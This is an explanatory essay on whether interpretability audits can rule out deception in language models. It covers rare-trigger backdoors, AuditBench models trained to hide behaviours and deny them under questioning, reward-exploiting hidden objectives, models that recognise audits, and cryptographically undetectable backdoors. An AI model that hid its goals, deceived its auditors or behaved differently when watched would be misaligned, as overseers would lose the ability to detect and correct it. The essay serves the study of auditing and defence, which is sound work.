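Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to hope that researchers could understand nearly everything important in a model. By the time of a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda had given up on ruling out deception by explaining so much of a model that the rest could not contain it. The interviewer said that if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%, and if they understood 99%, it could be in the last 1%. Nanda agreed, but added that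 no other method can give a guarantee either, and compared guaranteeing that a model is not deceptive to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* described the team's move away from complete understanding and towards methods that researchers can test on today's models.

The same argument applies at 99.9%, but its force depends on what the percentage measures. Let $f(x)$ be the full model's score on input $x$, and $g(x)$ the score when only the understood part is running. The unexplained part contributes

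$$r(x) = f(x) - g(x).$$

Suppose the score is the logit of a true answer minus the logit of a false one. If the understood part favours the true answer by at least 2 logits on every input, and $|r(x)|$ never exceeds 0.5, then the full model always favours the true answer, whatever the unexplained part is doing and whether or not anyone would call it deceptive. Such a worst-case bound would answer Nanda's argument for that score and those inputs.

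A bound on the average is much weaker. If the average of $|r(x)|$ is at most $\varepsilon$, Markov's inequality gives

$$P\big(|r(x)| \ge t\big) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{t}.$$

With an average of 0.002 logits, the unexplained part could still change the score by 2 logits on up to 0.1% of inputs.

The average effect is almost useless for ruling out a mechanism that acts only on a rare trigger. Suppose the understood part contributes 2 logits on every input, while the unexplained part contributes 2 logits on one input in ten million and nothing on the rest. The unexplained part then accounts for about 0.00001% of the average effect. Explaining 99.9% of the average effect would leave 0.1% unexplained, which is 10,000 times the hidden mechanism's share. As with the sleeper agents described earlier, a test set without the trigger would show no unexplained effect at all.

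One reply to Nanda's argument is that developers could delete whatever they don't understand and run only the rest. This would require the rest to be both good enough to use and understood, and so far it is neither. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) used a crosscoder, which describes several layers with one shared list of features, to study a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The crosscoder's reconstruction recovered more than 90% of the performance that zero ablation destroyed in the first layer, but only 13% in the last.

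Labels can also mislead. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced some words with synonyms in a sentence about cultivating a pathogen. The most active features then described workplace culture instead, and an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through. In a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, the 20 most active features before and after replacing a single word had a Jaccard overlap of 0.27 in the worst layer. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of these small rewordings. Even with accurate labels, a deceptive strategy could arise from many features that each look harmless.

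### The case for optimism

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He described the long-term goal as a check-up for models, like an MRI scan, that would be highly likely to reveal problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He bet that this would be possible within five to ten years, and wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

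Detecting most problems is a more modest goal than proving that none exist. A scan that found 90% of tumours would be very valuable, even though a clear result wouldn't prove that a patient had none. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but in the essay Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, an auditor who read the whole list would have seen about 3% of the features at most.

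*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a reason to expect that the important part won't be hidden in the remainder. A model could learn to answer "no" automatically when asked whether it is misaligned. But to deceive only when it won't be caught, and to keep its story consistent, it probably needs a strong internal representation of the truth and of the fact that it is concealing the truth. If so, researchers could read that representation without understanding the rest of the network.

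To show why outputs may not be enough, the team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question. The model convincingly denied having this goal when another model questioned it, unless the questioner supplied a password. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda says that when users trick a model into helping with a harmful request, the model often still represents the request as harmful, and simple probes can detect this. But these probes detect harmful requests from users, which are much easier to label than a model's own intention to deceive.

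The disagreement is therefore largely about what deception looks like inside a model. Nanda thinks there might be a neat concept meaning "I'm lying to you right now", or deception might emerge from many simple rules of thumb. A probe would be much more sensitive in the first case. The FAR.AI team acknowledges that its favoured methods may pick out the wrong representation or fail on new kinds of input, and considers it risky to deploy an untrusted model with lie detection as the only safeguard. Even on the optimistic view, the strength of a negative result depends on how well the detector has worked on models that do deceive.

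### Audits as searches

Researchers can measure how often searches succeed by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. In the best-known auditing game, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that rewarded it during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. The FAR.AI team adds that the team that failed could only talk to the model. Together, these accounts imply that all three teams with access to the weights succeeded.

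This is an impressive result but a small sample. If a search succeeds in $n$ out of $n$ independent attempts, the lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is $0.025^{1/n}$. For three attempts this is 0.29, so the data are compatible with a search that misses the objective 71% of the time. (The one-sided version, which matches the rule of three, gives 0.37.) All three teams also examined the same model, so their success is evidence of how reliably people find this objective, but only one example of the kinds of objective they can find.

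*AuditBench* has far more data. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. They trained in each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

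| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The investigator writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | | 34.5% to 35.0% |
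| Petri | Provides conversations that another auditing program held with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction associated with honest answers to the activations | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts, which the investigator often failed to do itself. The three best results all used the helper, and there was no benefit without it.

Tools that read or change the model's activations did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator didn't work out what was wrong. The low scores are therefore partly due to how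 the investigator used the evidence, and a more capable investigator would probably do better.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of training and 22.2% for the hardest. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the easiest type, but on the hardest type no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

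The next table uses the earlier formula and some of these figures to calculate how probable it is, once a search has found nothing, that the mechanism is absent. The last two columns assume an 80% and a 50% probability of absence before the search.

| Search | Sensitivity | Starting from 80% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tool, hardest models | 22.2% | 84% | 56% |
| Three successes in three, lower end of the interval | 29% | 85% | 59% |
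| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% | 86% | 61% |
| Text completion with a helper, all models | 58.0% | 90% | 70% |
| Text completion with a helper, easiest models | 86.6% | 97% | 88% |

These results are probably too favourable. The investigator knew there was something to find, so never had to decide whether a model had a fault at all. In a real audit, someone would have to check all ten guesses and would sometimes dismiss the right one along with the wrong ones. The formula also assumes no false alarms, but models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have.

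Repeating an audit can help a lot or not at all. Five independent attempts will find 97% of hidden behaviours if the tool has a 50% chance of finding each one every time, but only half of them if it always finds the same half. The results in *AuditBench* fall between these two cases. Ordinary chat revealed an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Petri revealed the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. After one thorough search, an auditor should therefore usually try a different kind of tool.

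### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

An auditor would need a collection of naturally deceptive models to measure directly how often a search finds deception that arose in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's benefits on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while a natural problem might be spread more widely. Developers also fix many of the problems they notice, so those that remain are the ones that earlier tests missed.

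But planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had taught the models to imitate one-word answers and damaged their other abilities. On a test of general conversation, they scored 85.7% of what the unmodified model did, and another model could easily recognise their written reasoning.

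Wang, Bau and Wallace then planted the same rules by a gentler method, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. This repaired much of the damage. The logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a network into the words they would produce at the end, improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. In 19 versions of another model, the logit lens worked better the closer a version's general knowledge was to the original's (rank correlation 0.76).

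The bias can therefore go in either direction, so if sensitivity is 58% on planted behaviours, it could be higher or lower on natural ones. Researchers could reasonably plant the same behaviour in several ways, check that each model still works normally, and report the lowest sensitivity alongside the average. That still wouldn't cover a model that had learned to recognise audits and behave differently during them.

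### What can mathematical proofs rule out?

Unlike a sample, a proof can cover every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 tiny transformers. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and its task was to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all.

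The researchers wanted shorter proofs. They found that the attention head attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Because its output is a weighted average, they could prove that a model that gets certain simple sequences right must also get more complicated ones right. This meant they had to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. They assumed the values that would do the most harm for the parts of the network they couldn't explain. This is a worst-case version of ablation, and it gives the kind of bound that would answer Nanda's argument.

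| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Use the simple sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use a fuller explanation of the network | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first, but it leaves the model's answer unconstrained on up to 4.7% of inputs, or about 790,000 sequences. Any one of those sequences could be enough to trigger a backdoor. Trying every input leaves no gap, but it is impossible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens.

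Shorter proofs become less useful in larger networks because worst-case errors build up. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to construct a proof from a crosscoder automatically. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error and $\tau_l$ is the new error it adds. To take some invented numbers, if every layer can double the error and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound after 12 layers is about 41. The real error is usually far smaller, because errors rarely combine in the worst possible way, but a proof has to allow for it unless someone can explain why it can't happen. With this method, the researchers got a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for a whole model.

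Another approach, like the circuit guarantees described earlier, covers only a small region around one input. Ladner and Althoff bounded the largest difference between parts of GPT-2 and the interpretable networks that replace them, over a region containing rewordings of a sentence. Retraining one sparse autoencoder for this purpose tightened the bound by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of its 20 most active features. They also had to treat each layer separately, because current verification tools can't handle the full model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides similar guarantees for attention, such as that the same tokens receive the most attention throughout a region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* can also cover a continuous range of replacement values in an ablation, but its experiments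 used only image models.

Tan and colleagues note that both approaches currently work only on small models. Even if a regional guarantee were available for a frontier model, it wouldn't prove the universal claim, because a trigger could lie outside the region. Some backdoors may also be undetectable even with better tools. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor in certain simple kinds of model that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. That result concerns deliberate sabotage and gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce such a backdoor.

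### Wording a negative finding

When developers release a new model, they often publish a report on its safety tests, called a system card. Suppose that one contains the sentence "Our interpretability analysis found no evidence that the model deceives its users." This could be true after months of careful work, or after an afternoon with a broken script. A more informative version, with invented results, might be:

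> We searched layers 20 to 60 for single directions that make the model misreport its own goals. We found none that raise the rate of false reports by at least 1 percentage point on 3,000 questions about those goals, none of which contained a known trigger. The same search found 18 of 20 directions that we had planted in copies of the model to raise the rate by 1 to 2 points, so its sensitivity to planted directions is at least 72% (with 95% confidence).

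This version specifies the mechanism, the margin, the inputs, the search and its sensitivity. It also lists what the search left out, such as circuits with no single direction and questions with an unknown trigger.

Readers can then apply their own assumptions. Because the search has a sensitivity of 72%, finding nothing multiplies the odds that no such direction exists by about 3.6. A reader who suspects that natural directions are only half as easy to find as planted ones can use 36% instead, which reduces the factor to about 1.6.
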